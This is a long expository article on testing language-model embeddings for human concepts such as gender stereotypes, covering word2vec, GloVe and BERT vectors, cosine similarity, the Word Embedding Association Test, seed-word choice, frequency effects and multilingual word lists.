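# Testing Language Model Embeddings for Human Concepts such as Gender Stereotypes

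## What embeddings are and what it means to test them for a concept

An embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that a language model uses to represent a word or a sentence. Software cannot calculate with spellings, so the model replaces each word with its vector. Training tends to give words with similar meanings similar vectors, but the vectors also reflect other associations in the training text. If people write about men mostly in connection with offices and about women mostly in connection with homes, the vectors for male and female names will differ accordingly.

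Researchers test embeddings for concepts, meaning ideas that people can name, such as gender or a stereotype about gender. They write lists of words that stand for the concept and measure how the vectors of those lists relate. Developers run these tests to find out what a model has learned before they use it, and psychologists and sociologists run them to study the culture that produced the text the model learned from.

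### How words get their vectors

The older kind of embedding gives a word the same vector wherever it appears, and for that reason researchers call it static. It rests on an idea that the linguist J. R. Firth put forward in 1957, that one can know a word by the company it keeps. The program word2vec, which a team around Tomas Mikolov released in 2013, turns this idea into a guessing exercise. In its skip-gram version the program moves through a text word by word and tries to predict the neighbours of each. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) has a small example: with "loves" as the centre word and a window of two words on either side, the words to predict are "the", "man", "his" and "son". The formula for the prediction, as *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (2013) gives it, is

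$$p(o \mid c) = \frac{\exp(u_o \cdot v_c)}{\sum_{w} \exp(u_w \cdot v_c)}$$

where $v_c$ is the vector of the centre word, $u_o$ is the vector of a neighbouring word, and the dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the products. (Every word has two vectors, one for each role.) The sum below the line runs over the whole vocabulary, often 100,000 to 10 million words, so programmers use cheaper approximations in practice. Training adjusts the numbers until the words that really do stand nearby get high probabilities on average. Close neighbours count for more than distant ones: *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (2013) describes drawing the window size at random for each word, up to a maximum of ten in the experiments, so that distant words enter the training less often.

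This procedure uses no information about what words mean. The vectors for "nurse" and "doctor" become similar because both are trained to predict nearby words such as "hospital" and "patient", and the easiest way to get the same predictions is to have centre vectors that point in much the same direction. If "she" and "her" appear near "nurse" more often than near "doctor", the vector for "nurse" will shift towards those of other words that often appear near "she". GloVe, the other widely used static method, works from counts of how often words occur near each other and produces vectors of the same general kind. Its largest public version was trained on 840 billion words of web text and has 2.2 million vectors of 300 numbers each.

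A static embedding gives each spelling a single vector, even when the word has unrelated uses, such as "Will", which is both a man's name and a verb. Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) faced this problem when they studied first names in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*. They measured how far each name's vector lay from the centre of all the name vectors and discarded the farthest fifth as the least name-like.

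Contextual models such as BERT, which Google released in 2018, compute a vector for each occurrence of a word from the sentence around it. Each layer of the model updates the vectors from the layer below, using the other words in the sentence. The basic version of BERT has 12 layers, so a word that occurs in 1,000 sentences has 12,000 vectors. Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, examined BERT, ELMo and GPT-2 and found that two occurrences of the same word had more similar vectors than two different words did, though the similarity was much weaker in the upper layers. On average, a single static vector could account for less than 5% of the variance in a word's contextual vectors. BERT therefore has no single vector for "nurse", and anyone who wants to test the word has to choose which sentences and which layer to take its vectors from.

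### Measuring how close two words are

The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

$$\cos(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}$$

The bars stand for a vector's length. The cosine is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Suppose each vector had only two numbers, with "career" at (1, 0), "family" at (0, 1), "John" at (4, 3) and "Amy" at (3, 4). Both name vectors have length 5. The cosine of "John" and "career" is (4 × 1 + 3 × 0) / (5 × 1) = 0.8, and that of "John" and "family" is 0.6. "Amy" has a cosine of 0.6 with "career" and 0.8 with "family". Doubling the vector for "John" to (8, 6) would not change its cosines, because they depend only on direction.

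In this example, "John" and "Amy" have a high cosine with each other, 0.96, because both are first names. The difference between them shows up only in how similar each name is to "career" relative to "family". Caliskan-Islam and colleagues point out that cosines between word vectors have no intuitive interpretation by themselves, which is a large part of why concept tests compare cosines instead of interpreting each one separately.

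### From a concept to a hypothesis

Single words are also too noisy to test a concept reliably. If "programmer" lies closer to "man" than to "woman", that suggests a gender stereotype, but the difference could also come from an unrelated use of one of the words. Researchers therefore represent each side of a concept with a set of words. *Visual Comparison of Language Model Adaptation* (Sevastjanova, Cakmak and colleagues, 2022) presents a tool for comparing models in which each concept consists of two opposed lists, such as male and female names, positive and negative human qualities, or words for family and for career.

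A hypothesis needs two such pairs. For the stereotype that men have careers and women have families, Caliskan-Islam and colleagues took these sets:

- eight male names, among them John, Kevin and Bill
- eight female names, among them Amy, Sarah and Donna
- eight career words, such as "executive", "salary", "office" and "business"
- eight family words, such as "home", "children", "cousins" and "wedding"

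Each name's score is its average cosine with the career words minus its average cosine with the family words. In the two-number example, "John" scores +0.2 and "Amy" scores −0.2. The hypothesis is that the male names have a higher average score than the female names. This can be true even if the male names are closer to the family words than to the career words.

The null hypothesis is that splitting the names into male and female matters no more than randomly splitting the same sixteen names into two groups of eight. The Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) precisely defines both the score and the comparison with random splits. On GloVe vectors, the test supported the career hypothesis, with a p-value below 0.001.

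### The experiment behind the design

The design comes from a psychological test, the Implicit Association Test (IAT), which infers associations from how quickly people sort words. *Measuring Individual Differences in Implicit Cognition* (Greenwald, McGhee and Schwartz, 1998) introduced it. In one version, a participant first presses the left key for names of flowers and the right key for names of insects, and then presses left for pleasant words and right for unpleasant ones. In the third step the two tasks alternate, so flowers and pleasant words share a key. The participant then practises with flowers and insects swapped, and in the fifth step the tasks alternate again, now with insects and pleasant words on the same key. Someone who associates flowers with pleasantness sorts faster in the third step than in the fifth. Among 32 students the average difference was about 167 milliseconds,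 with an effect size of 1.35 standard deviations on log-transformed times, which is conventionally considered large. Later versions used names and words for social groups, and the career and family lists above come from one that 38,797 people completed online.

Psychologists still disagree about what an individual's IAT score measures and how well it predicts behaviour. *Understanding and using the Implicit Association Test* (2009), a meta-analysis of 122 research reports, found an average correlation of 0.27 between IAT scores and behaviour, judgements or bodily reactions, against 0.36 for questionnaires, although the IAT did better than questionnaires at predicting behaviour between Black and white people. In 2013, Frederick Oswald and other critics calculated an average of 0.15 for that racial domain, instead of the earlier 0.24, and called the tests poor predictors. Greenwald, Banaji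 and Nosek (2015), in *Statistically Small Effects of the Implicit Association Test*, attributed most of the gap to the critics' inclusion of correlations that no theory had predicted, and argued that even small correlations matter when they affect many people. Kurdi, Seitchik and colleagues (2018), in *Relationship Between the Implicit Association Test and Intergroup Behavior*, found that the correlation varied with study design, averaging 0.37 in the studies best suited to detect a link and 0.02 in the least suited. Schimmack (2021), in *Invalid Claims About the Validity of Implicit Association Tests*, argued that the IAT measures mostly the same attitudes as questionnaires, with more error.

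Proponents and sceptics have since run a joint study of 2,114 white Americans, reported in *On the relationship between indirect measures of Black versus White racial attitudes* (Axt, Connor and colleagues, 2026). Questionnaires explained about 45% of the variance in discriminatory behaviour, and indirect measures such as the IAT explained about another 2.5%. The argument continues, and a blog post, Replication Index's *Is the Implicit Association Test Too Big To Fail?* (2025), criticises the project for not including a critic with psychometric training.

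The dispute over the IAT probably matters less for embeddings, because it is mostly about individuals and an embedding pools the writing of a great many people. A test on an embedding is therefore at best a loose analogue of an IAT averaged over a population. For the same reason, the effect sizes are not comparable. The career test gave 1.81 on GloVe and 0.72 on people, but the first figure describes variation among sixteen names and the second describes variation among thousands of participants, so they don't show that the embedding is more than twice as biased. One warning from the dispute does apply directly. An association can be real and easy to reproduce but still predict very little of what people do, and the same could be true of a model.

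### Definition, fact and stereotype

Suppose a test finds "queen", "nurse" and "poetry" all closer to female words than to male ones. These results could have different explanations. A queen is a woman by definition, and an embedding that didn't reflect this would be defective. The definition of a nurse doesn't involve gender, but most nurses are women, so accurate reporting about hospitals will put "nurse" near "she". The link between women and poetry, as opposed to mathematics, is a stereotype, a general belief about a group that people apply to its members whether or not it fits them.

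Cosine similarity cannot separate these, because all of them affect the vectors in the same way, by changing which words occur near each other. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues scored 50 occupation words for their association with female words, using nearly the same calculation as in their stereotype tests. The scores correlated at 0.90 with the percentage of women in each occupation in US labour statistics. A high score for "nurse" is therefore not evidence of a stereotype unless something else rules out the possibility that it only reflects the share of nurses who are women. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues also argue that prejudice differs from other regularities only in the harm it does, which implies that no algorithm could identify it without knowledge of the society concerned.

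Researchers can partly separate stereotypes from definitions through their choice of words. None of the sixteen career and family words has gender in its definition. If the family list had included "wife" and "mother", female names would have been closer to it because of what those words mean, regardless of any stereotype. The influence of facts is harder to exclude. If journalists correctly report that most executives at some company are men, male names move closer to "executive" even if nobody believes that women are unfit for the job. The career score is therefore most likely a mixture of fact and stereotype. The two are hard to separate even in principle, because beliefs about who belongs in a job influence who takes it, and vice versa.

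### What it means to fix the concept in advance

Another way to study an embedding is to explore it by listing the nearest neighbours of a word, seeing which of them change from one model to another, and looking for anything odd. Exploration always finds something, and a researcher can nearly always think of an explanation for it. Sevastjanova and colleagues prefer concepts that the user defines beforehand because these permit more specific hypotheses, and their interviews with language researchers supported this preference. The career hypothesis can fail, for instance if female names lean further towards career words, or if random splits of the names give equally large differences. Taking the words from elsewhere makes the test stronger still. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues used lists that psychologists had already published, which left little room for picking words that gave the desired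 answer.

However, such a test finds only the associations that someone thought to look for. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues report that they found every bias from the psychological literature that they tried. This is impressive, but it doesn't show how many associations the vectors contain that no psychologist has studied. Sevastjanova and colleagues came across one in a version of BERT that developers had trained to be less gendered. When the model received words without a sentence, even the names of countries had moved closer to female pronouns than to male ones. A test with only names and careers would have missed this. Opposed lists also restrict how a test can represent a concept. A test of gender with one male list and one female list has no place for people who are neither, whatever the embedding may contain about them.

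In order, a full test goes like this:

1. State the concept and the hypothesis, including which way the difference should go.
2. Write the word sets, or take them from earlier work, and check that the model has usable vectors for the words.
3. Obtain the vectors. With a static embedding this means looking them up; with a contextual model it means choosing sentences and a layer, or giving the model each word alone.
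4. Compute the cosines, combine them into a score, and compare the score with what random splits of the words would give.
5. Check whether the overall shape of the vector space distorts the score, and correct for it if so.
6. Repeat the measurement with the same word sets on any other models of interest.
7. Compare the scores with evidence from outside the embeddings: human judgements, social statistics and what the models do when people use them.

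## Choosing the words that stand for a concept

A concept test depends on its word sets, also called seed words or seeds. Two researchers who test the same concept with different sets can reach different conclusions. In *Bad Seeds*, Antoniak and Mimno (2021) collected 178 sets from 18 highly cited papers on measuring bias in text and tried to trace where the words came from. This was difficult because some researchers gave no reason for their choices and some lists existed only in code. They never found one paper's full list.

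### Where the words come from

Six of the 18 papers borrowed their words from psychology or another social science, as the career test did. But psychologists wrote these lists for tests that people take at a keyboard. One list of unpleasant words includes "divorce", "jail", "poverty" and "cancer", which a participant only has to recognise as bad things. They are also news topics, and if journalists write about poverty mostly in connection with one group, that group will score as unpleasant even if no journalist expresses dislike of it.

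Two papers took names or occupations from government records such as the US census. These records are American, but the text a model was trained on may not be. The records can also fail to distinguish the groups being compared. In 2018 Garg and colleagues used one list of 20 surnames for Black Americans and another for white Americans. The lists are identical except that one has "Howard" where the other has "Nelson".

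Two other papers asked online workers to check or rate words. This is a good way to find out which stereotypes people hold now, but the workers' stereotypes can also end up in the definition of the concept. In Empath, a lexicon that such workers helped make, the words for ugliness include "fat" and "wrinkled", and the words for domestic work include "mom" and "mum". Because "mom" and "mum" already refer to women, using the second list to test whether a text associates women with housework builds part of that association into the test.

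Three papers adapted existing dictionaries, mostly lists of positive and negative words, which earlier researchers had validated on other kinds of text. Seven extracted words from the text they were studying, which guarantees that the words occur there but lets in odd ones unless somebody cleans the list. In five, the researchers chose the words by hand, usually after close reading, so the choice depends on their judgement and prejudices. Seven re-used lists from earlier bias research, which is convenient and makes results comparable, but a word that was common and unambiguous in one collection of text may be rare or mean something else in another. (The counts add up to more than 18 because many papers combined sources.)

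### What happens when the list changes

Antoniak and Mimno tested how much the choice of words matters by training word2vec on four collections: New York Times articles (7 million words), Wikipedia articles (99 million), and reader reviews of romance novels (25 million) and of history and biography books (14 million). They trained 20 models per collection, each on a random resample of the documents, to measure how much the results depended on which documents were included.

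Antoniak and Mimno imagined a scholar who wants to know whether reviewers in one genre portray women more negatively than reviewers in another. They took six published word sets for women and measured how similar each was to the average vector of a set of unpleasant words. The results were consistent across the six sets in romance reviews but varied widely in history and biography reviews, so the scholar's answer would depend on which set she picked. They found similar variation in a public model trained on about 100 billion words of Google News, so the small size of the review collections can't fully explain it.

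Some of this spread is less alarming than it looks. One of the six sets lists stereotypically female occupations, such as "nanny" and "receptionist", and a careful scholar would not have used it to stand for women in general. Another contains "empress", "queen" and "duchess", which in a history review probably refer to a few particular people. But all six sets were published under a label like "female", and a researcher who chooses a published list by its label would not notice these differences.

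They also devised a score for whether a pair of sets is distinct enough to use, which they call coherence. It works like this:

1. Average the vectors in each set and take the direction from one average to the other.
2. Rank every word in the vocabulary by its cosine similarity with that direction.
3. Find the mean rank of each set, take the difference, and scale it to run from 0 to 1.

On the Wikipedia text, the career and family sets scored 0.933, meaning that nearly the whole vocabulary lay between their mean ranks. The Black and white surname lists share 19 of their 20 names, so their mean ranks can differ by at most a twentieth of the vocabulary, and the direction between their averages is the direction from "Nelson" to "Howard". Their score of 0.050 therefore has almost nothing to do with race. Comparing lists for the same concept is more informative. A short pair of gender lists of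 pronouns and family terms ("sister", "mother", "she" against "brother", "father", "he") scored 0.909, while a long pair that included "countrywoman", "sororal" and "witches" against "countryman", "fraternal" and "wizards" scored only 0.375.

A high separation score doesn't show that a pair of word sets captures the intended concept. When Antoniak and Mimno generated sets automatically from random words and their nearest neighbours, the pair "mile, miles, yards, yard, feet" and "example, instance, purposes, explanation, shorthand" scored 1.000. Bad lists may even score higher than better ones. On a related measure of how well a single direction accounts for the difference between two sets, a pair of lists of stereotyped roles ("slave" and "criminal" for Black people, "manager" and "executive" for white people) scored higher than a pair of lists of first names.

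The original code was never public, so van der Togt, Tiyavorabun and colleagues (2022), in *[Re] Badder Seeds*, rewrote it all, with help from Antoniak by email. They reproduced most of the results. The sets for women again gave very different scores. On the New York Times articles, the career and family sets had a coherence of 0.999 and the surname lists 0.053. Antoniak and Mimno had reported that the more similar two sets are, the less well a single direction captures the difference between them. This held in the Wikipedia and newspaper text, but in the book reviews the trend was almost absent or slightly reversed.

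In the reproduction, lists of male and female first names matching those in the career test had a coherence of only 0.093 on the newspaper articles. The same names gave a clear result on GloVe vectors, which were trained on far more text. In 7 million words of news, each name probably refers to a handful of people, so its vector mostly describes those people.

### Common words and rare words

A rare word has a noisy vector because it appears in few contexts in the training data. Large differences in frequency between words also distort the scores, even when every word is common enough to have a good vector.

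In *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics*, Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues (2023) showed that a word's frequency alone can affect its gender score. They shuffled all the words of English Wikipedia five times and trained word2vec and GloVe on the results. Shuffling preserves each word's frequency but removes its context, so no word should have any association with gender. They then scored each word by how much more similar it was to female words than to male words. Common words scored as male, and more strongly so the more often they occurred, with large effects from about 10,000 occurrences upwards. With GloVe, rare words scored as female.

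This is probably because a word's vector reflects how often the word occurs as well as which words it occurs with, so frequent words tend to have similar vectors. "He" occurs 11.8 million times in this text and "she" only 3.5 million times, so the vectors of other frequent words are more similar to the vector for "he".

In a related experiment, Valentini, Sosa and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings*, changed the frequency of "he" and left the rest of the text nearly unchanged. They deleted random sentences containing "he" until it occurred one million, 100,000 or 10,000 times. The remaining sentences used "he" as before, but with GloVe, once the word was rare enough, "war" and "battle", which human raters consider male, scored as more female than "hostess", and "lioness" could score as more male than "wrestler". They found similar shifts when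 they changed the frequency of "European" in a comparison with "African", and of "poor" in a comparison with "rich".

Some of this distortion should cancel in a test with four sets. It arises when two opposed sets differ in frequency, and its size depends on how frequent the scored word is. If the male and female words are equally common, both should shift by about the same amount, and the shift disappears when one average is subtracted from the other. Matching frequencies within each pair of sets is therefore an easy precaution. Researchers can also skip vectors and count how often words occur near each other. In the shuffled text, a score based on these counts did not clearly depend on frequency, but it leaned slightly towards male at all frequencies. Direct counts miss associations that run through synonyms, however, so the researcher may need longer word lists.

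### Words that carry a second meaning

Valentini, Sosa and colleagues compared ethnic groups using "African" and "European" rather than "black" and "white" because the colour words are more ambiguous. Phrases such as "black car" and "white wall" would have affected the measurement. Such ambiguity usually adds noise, but it can also bias the result if the second meaning is related to the other pair of word sets.

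Names cause more trouble because a name signals several things about a person. "Latoya" suggests a woman, an American, a Black person and, to many readers, a certain generation and social class. If a list of Black names is full of names like this while the list of white names is more mixed, a difference between the lists could reflect any of these traits. Antoniak and Mimno cite a 2019 study by Sedoc and Ungar, who found that names and pronouns can pick out different directions in a contextual model, and that a direction intended to represent gender sometimes represents age. Antoniak and Mimno also object to treating names as equivalent to race or gender, because the correlation is only rough.

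### Other languages

Most of the published word sets are in English, and the obvious way to test another language is to translate them. *Are We Consistently Biased?* (Lauscher and Glavaš, 2019) translated the lists in the Word Embedding Association Test to make an early multilingual version. *Global Voices, Local Biases* (Mukherjee, Raj and colleagues, 2023) presented WEATHub, which covers 24 languages. Native speakers corrected automatic translations, added gendered forms where the language has them, and contributed five extra words per category. The Greek contributor, for example, added "anemone" to the flowers. WEATHub leaves out the tests that use Black and white American names because that contrast has little relevance in most of the 24 languages.

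They recommend human translation over Google Translate, partly because the human lists more often produced larger effects. This is a weak argument, since a larger effect is not necessarily more accurate. Their German result is better evidence. A gender test was significant with Google's translations, but not with the human translations, gendered forms and local words.

#### Grammatical gender

Grammatical gender can also affect such a test, as it does in German. The word for "sun" is feminine in German and masculine in Spanish, and the word for "moon" is the reverse. McCurdy and Serbetçi (2020), in *Grammatical gender associations outweigh topical gender bias in crosslinguistic word embeddings*, trained word2vec on film and television subtitles in four languages and compared nouns like these with male and female words. In both German and Spanish, masculine nouns were closer to the male words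 and feminine nouns to the female words, with an effect size of 1.9 (the two groups of nouns differed by 1.9 standard deviations). The career and family test gave an effect size of 1.6 in English and 1.0 in Dutch, two languages that don't sort nouns into masculine and feminine in this way. The effect size in German was 0.85, and neither the German nor the Spanish result was statistically significant.

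A translated list can therefore end up testing grammar. The German words for family, marriage and wedding (*Familie*, *Ehe*, *Hochzeit*) are all feminine, so they would probably be closer to female words whatever Germans believe about women. McCurdy and Serbetçi wrote balanced lists of five masculine and five feminine nouns for each topic. The difference between career and family vanished among the masculine nouns in both languages, but was much larger among the feminine nouns. They also reduced every word in the text to its dictionary form, which removes gendered articles and endings. This eliminated most of the grammatical effect but also weakened the career stereotype in English and German, possibly because it replaced "she" with "he", discarding some of the evidence. Zhou, Shi and colleagues (2019), in *Examining Gender Bias in Languages with Grammatical Gender*, instead left the text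 unchanged. They found a direction for grammatical gender in the vectors and removed it from the direction for gender in meaning.

#### Dutch

Dutch nouns mostly avoid this problem, but the pronoun *zij* is ambiguous because it means both "she" and "they". Chávez Mulsa and Spanakis (2020), in *Evaluating Bias In Dutch Word Embeddings*, kept *zij* out of their female lists. When they needed a single pair of words to represent gender, they tried several and chose *man* and *vrouw* (man and woman). These are better, but they also mean husband and wife, which matters if the other lists are about family. They also translated "cousins" as *neven*, which normally refers to male cousins or nephews, so the Dutch family list contains a male word that the English one did not.

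The Dutch study kept the English first names for its career test. Four of the six static Dutch models gave significant effects, between 1.5 and 1.9, while the two trained on the Sonar corpus gave nonsignificant effects of 0.7 and 0.5. This disagreement is hard to interpret because the names come from another country. The study also provides an alternative list of popular Dutch names, taken from the records of the national social insurance bank.

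#### Local stereotypes

Even a perfectly translated word list tests for the stereotypes of the country where it originated. Rankwiler and Kurpicz-Briki, in *Evaluating Labor Market Biases Reflected in German Word Embeddings*, compared translated lists with lists based on a workshop of German-speaking experts in fields such as human resources, law and machine learning. The translated tests, which link men to mathematics or science and women to the arts, had effect sizes of 0.23 and 0.11 on static embeddings, neither close to significant. Of the four sets based directly on the workshop, three gave significant results on both static and contextual embeddings. One linked old age to words about being unproductive, and another linked women to hobbies such as baking and ballet. The experts were there to name biases they had noticed, so it's not surprising that many of their suggestions produced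 significant results. Still, a researcher who used only the translated lists would have concluded that German embeddings contain little gender bias.

The need for local words is greater in India, where caste and religion matter and the American lists have no equivalent for either. In *Socially Aware Bias Measurements for Hindi Language Representations*, Malik, Dev and colleagues (2022) tested Hindi embeddings for both kinds of bias and argued that the biases in a language's embeddings depend on the history and culture of the region where people speak it. An Indian surname often reveals a person's caste or religion. When Mukherjee and colleagues compared Hindi surnames with positive and negative adjectives, they found an effect of 1.41 and classified it as a religious bias, though caste may have contributed. Most of the comparable tests in Bengali, Marathi, Punjabi, Telugu and Urdu found nothing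 significant. We can't tell from the scores whether the prejudices leave fewer traces in those languages or lists modelled on the Hindi ones don't fit them.

First names need the same care. *Cultural Re-contextualization of Fairness Research in Language Technologies in India* (2022) reports that a test of gender bias in two models' predictions needed Indian names to detect the bias correctly. Existing methods had struggled to find gender bias in Hindi text, so Hada, Diddee and colleagues (2024), in *Akal Badi ya Bias*, collected examples from rural and low-income women. The women had varied ideas of what counts as bias. Lists written by engineers in a city might miss much of this.

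Developers still write such lists by hand. In *BhashaKritika*, Manoj, Rachamalla and colleagues (2025) used sets of 18 to 20 terms per language to check machine-written training text in ten Indian languages. The terms covered gender, caste, race, religion and region, and the text totaled 540 billion tokens (words or parts of words).

### People whom two lists leave out

*A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (Stańczak, 2023) summarises the literature on the modern sense of gender, which includes a person's own identity, how they express it, how others perceive them and what others expect of them. A male word list and a female word list cover a small part of this and leave out non-binary people. Valentini and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their work, as do Rankwiler and Kurpicz-Briki.

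Adding a third list, for non-binary gender, is hard. "They" mostly refers to groups. Newer pronouns such as "xe" are so rare that their frequency would probably affect the score more than their meaning. "Non-binary" is clear, but people use it mainly when writing about gender, whereas they use "John" when writing about anything. The third list would therefore differ from the male and female lists in topic and frequency as well as in gender, and a researcher could easily mistake the effects of topic and frequency for a stereotype.

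### A worked list

Suppose a researcher wants to test the career stereotype on vectors trained on English Wikipedia, with new lists. She will compare male and female words (the target sets) by their similarity to career and family words (the attribute sets). She decides against names, for the reasons above, and starts with ordinary gendered words. Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues give the counts for the usual candidates in 2021, after they had cleaned the text:

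| Male / female | Male count | Female count | Ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| his / hers | 9,603,118 | 5,706 | 1,683 |
| he / she | 11,815,189 | 3,517,570 | 3.4 |
| man / woman | 443,881 | 236,954 | 1.9 |
| son / daughter | 541,828 | 294,043 | 1.8 |
| brother / sister | 287,544 | 179,511 | 1.6 |
| boy / girl | 124,326 | 141,616 | 0.9 |
| male / female | 181,471 | 282,159 | 0.6 |

Coverage is not a problem here, since even "hers" occurs thousands of times. With a small collection of texts, she would need to set a minimum number of occurrences for each word. Antoniak and Mimno used 10, and Valentini and colleagues used 100.

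The words in the first two rows differ too much in frequency to be paired. "Hers" is the worst match, because "his" corresponds to both "her" in "her book" and "hers" in "the book is hers". "Son", "daughter", "brother" and "sister" are also unsuitable, because they are family words by definition. They would add a family meaning to both sides, but not necessarily the same associations, since "son" also appears in the names of firms. The frequencies of the remaining three pairs balance well. The male word is more common in one pair and the female word in the other two, and the geometric mean of the three ratios is 1.02.

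However, three pairs are too few. The significance test compares the real split with the other possible splits, and six words allow only 20 in total. Even if the real split scores highest, the p-value is 1 in 20, or 0.05. Adding the plurals ("men" and "women", "boys" and "girls", "males" and "females") makes six pairs and 924 splits, provided that their counts match too. But "man" and "men" occur in similar contexts, so the plurals are not really independent evidence, and a very small p-value would overstate how certain she can be.

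For the attribute sets, she writes down whatever words come to mind and then reads a few dozen random sentences containing each one. On Wikipedia, this rules out some obvious choices. "Office" often means elected office, "promotion" often refers to football clubs moving up a division, "home" often refers to where they play, and "family" is a rank in biology. Leaving "family" out of a family list feels wrong, and she would keep it for a collection of novels. She swaps words until the two sets have similar frequencies, and ends up with "career", "profession", "job", "salary", "employer" and "workplace" against "marriage", "wedding", "parents", "children", "relatives" and "siblings", none of which has gender in its definition.

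She should also record which male word goes with which female word. The Word Embedding Association Test ignores pairing, but methods that subtract one word of a pair from the other depend on it. When Antoniak and Mimno shuffled the partners in a standard list of gender pairs, so that "she" no longer went with "he", the single dominant gender direction disappeared. With pairs for social class, such as "richest" and "poorest", shuffling produced a direction that explained more of the variation than the intended pairs did. Pairs that look natural do not always work best, so she should test the pairing too.

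The last step is to repeat the test with a second list not derived from the first. Sutton, Lansdall-Welfare and Cristianini did this for the original career test in *Biased Embeddings from Wild Data* (2018), using GloVe vectors trained on Wikipedia and news. First they kept the names and replaced the career and family words with much longer lists from LIWC, a dictionary that psychologists use to sort words into categories. Male names were still closer to the work words and female names closer to the family words. Then they replaced the names with a far larger set from a baby-name website, and only minor differences remained.

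There are at least two possible explanations. The original names may be unusually stereotyped, perhaps because they were popular with a particular generation of Americans. Or the longer list may have diluted a real effect with rare names, names that both sexes use, and names that are also ordinary words. Filtering the long list for frequency and ambiguity and rerunning the test would help decide between them. Without that, the two results support only the conclusion that, in these vectors, the stereotype is clear for a few familiar names and weak or absent for names in general.

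## The word embedding association test

The career test produces 256 cosines, one for each pairing of sixteen names with sixteen career and family words, which is too many to interpret one by one. The Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) condenses them into a single score and estimates how likely such a score would be by chance. *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2017) defined the test in the form that researchers now use. It is the final version of the 2016 draft that lists Aylin Caliskan as Caliskan-Islam.

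### From cosines to a score

The test takes two target sets of equal size, X and Y, and two attribute sets, A and B. In the career test, X contains male names, Y female names, A career words and B family words. Each target word $w$ first gets an association, the difference between its average cosines with A and with B:

$$s(w, A, B) = \operatorname{mean}_{a \in A} \cos(w, a) - \operatorname{mean}_{b \in B} \cos(w, b)$$

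A positive value means that the word leans towards A. The test statistic adds up the associations in X and subtracts those in Y. With $s(w)$ as shorthand for $s(w, A, B)$, it is

$$S(X, Y, A, B) = \sum_{x \in X} s(x) - \sum_{y \in Y} s(y)$$

The effect size, d, uses means instead of sums and divides by the standard deviation of the associations across all the target words together:

$$d = \frac{\bar s_X - \bar s_Y}{\sigma}$$

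where $\bar s_X$ and $\bar s_Y$ are the mean associations of the words in X and in Y, and $\sigma$ is that standard deviation.

Finally, a permutation test gives the p-value:

$$p = \Pr_i\left[\,S(X_i, Y_i, A, B) \ge S(X, Y, A, B)\,\right]$$

Here $(X_i, Y_i)$ runs over every way of splitting the target words into two sets of equal size. The p-value is the share of these splits, including the real one, whose statistic is at least as large as the real one's. The test is one-sided, so a big difference in the unexpected direction gives a p-value near 1. (The published formula has ">" where this one has "≥", although the accompanying text describes a difference as large as the observed one "or greater". The text also describes shuffling the attribute words, whereas the formula shuffles the target words, and later researchers have followed the formula.)

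### A worked example

Suppose every vector has length 1 and lies in a plane, so an angle describes it completely. The only male word points to 0 degrees and the only female word to 90 degrees. The targets are four job titles, with "engineer" and "manager" in X and "teacher" and "nurse" in Y.

| Word | Angle | Cosine with male word | Cosine with female word | Association |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
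| engineer | 20° | 0.94 | 0.34 | 0.60 |
| manager | 30° | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| teacher | 50° | 0.64 | 0.77 | −0.12 |
| nurse | 70° | 0.34 | 0.94 | −0.60 |

The associations average 0.48 in X and −0.36 in Y, a gap of 0.84. Their standard deviation is 0.46, so d is about 1.83. This is the population standard deviation, which divides the sum of the squared deviations by the number of words. The sample version divides by one less and would give a d of 1.58. The published formula has only "std-dev", without specifying which version. *Semantic Properties of Cosine Based Bias Scores for Word Embeddings* (Schröder, Schulz and colleagues, 2024) uses the population version, and *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues, 2019) uses the sample version. With eight words in each set, the two results differ by only 3%.

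Four words allow six splits, and their test statistics are 1.68, 0.71, 0.24, −0.24, −0.71 and −1.68. Only the real split has a statistic of at least 1.68, so the p-value is 1/6, or about 0.17. Counted this way, no test with four target words can give a lower p-value, however strong the association in the vectors is. The published formula uses a strict ">" and counts only splits with a larger statistic than the real one, so it would give a p-value of 0, which implies far more confidence than four words can justify.

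Two sets of eight target words can be split in 12,870 ways, so the p-value can be as low as about 0.00008. With 25 words in each set, there are over 126 trillion ways, so programs usually check a random sample. A small p-value means that a random division of these target words would rarely produce as large a difference in association. Because the attribute words stay fixed, it does not show that another list of career words would give the same result.

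### The original results

Caliskan and colleagues ran ten tests on the public GloVe vectors. Eight copied an Implicit Association Test (IAT), a timed sorting task for people.

| Target sets | Attribute sets | Words per target set | d in people | d in GloVe |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flowers / insects | Pleasant / unpleasant | 25 | 1.35 | 1.50 |
| Instruments / weapons | Pleasant / unpleasant | 25 | 1.66 | 1.53 |
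| European / African American names | Pleasant / unpleasant | 32 | 1.17 | 1.41 |
| The same contrast, names from a résumé experiment | Pleasant / unpleasant | 16 | none | 1.50 |
| The same résumé names | Pleasant / unpleasant, shorter lists | 16 | none | 1.28 |
| Male / female names | Career / family | 8 | 0.72 | 1.81 |
| Mathematics / arts | Male / female | 8 | 0.82 | 1.06 |
| Science / arts | Male / female | 8 | 1.47 | 1.24 |
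| Mental / physical disease | Temporary / permanent | 6 | 1.01 | 1.38 |
| Young / old people's names | Pleasant / unpleasant | 8 | 1.42 | 1.21 |

All ten effects went in the predicted direction, and the largest p-value was 0.018, for mathematics and arts. The flower and musical instrument tests served as a check on the method, because nearly everyone prefers flowers to insects and the preference is uncontroversial. GloVe reproduced these preferences from word counts alone, so it is more plausible that the other scores also reflect something in the text it was trained on.

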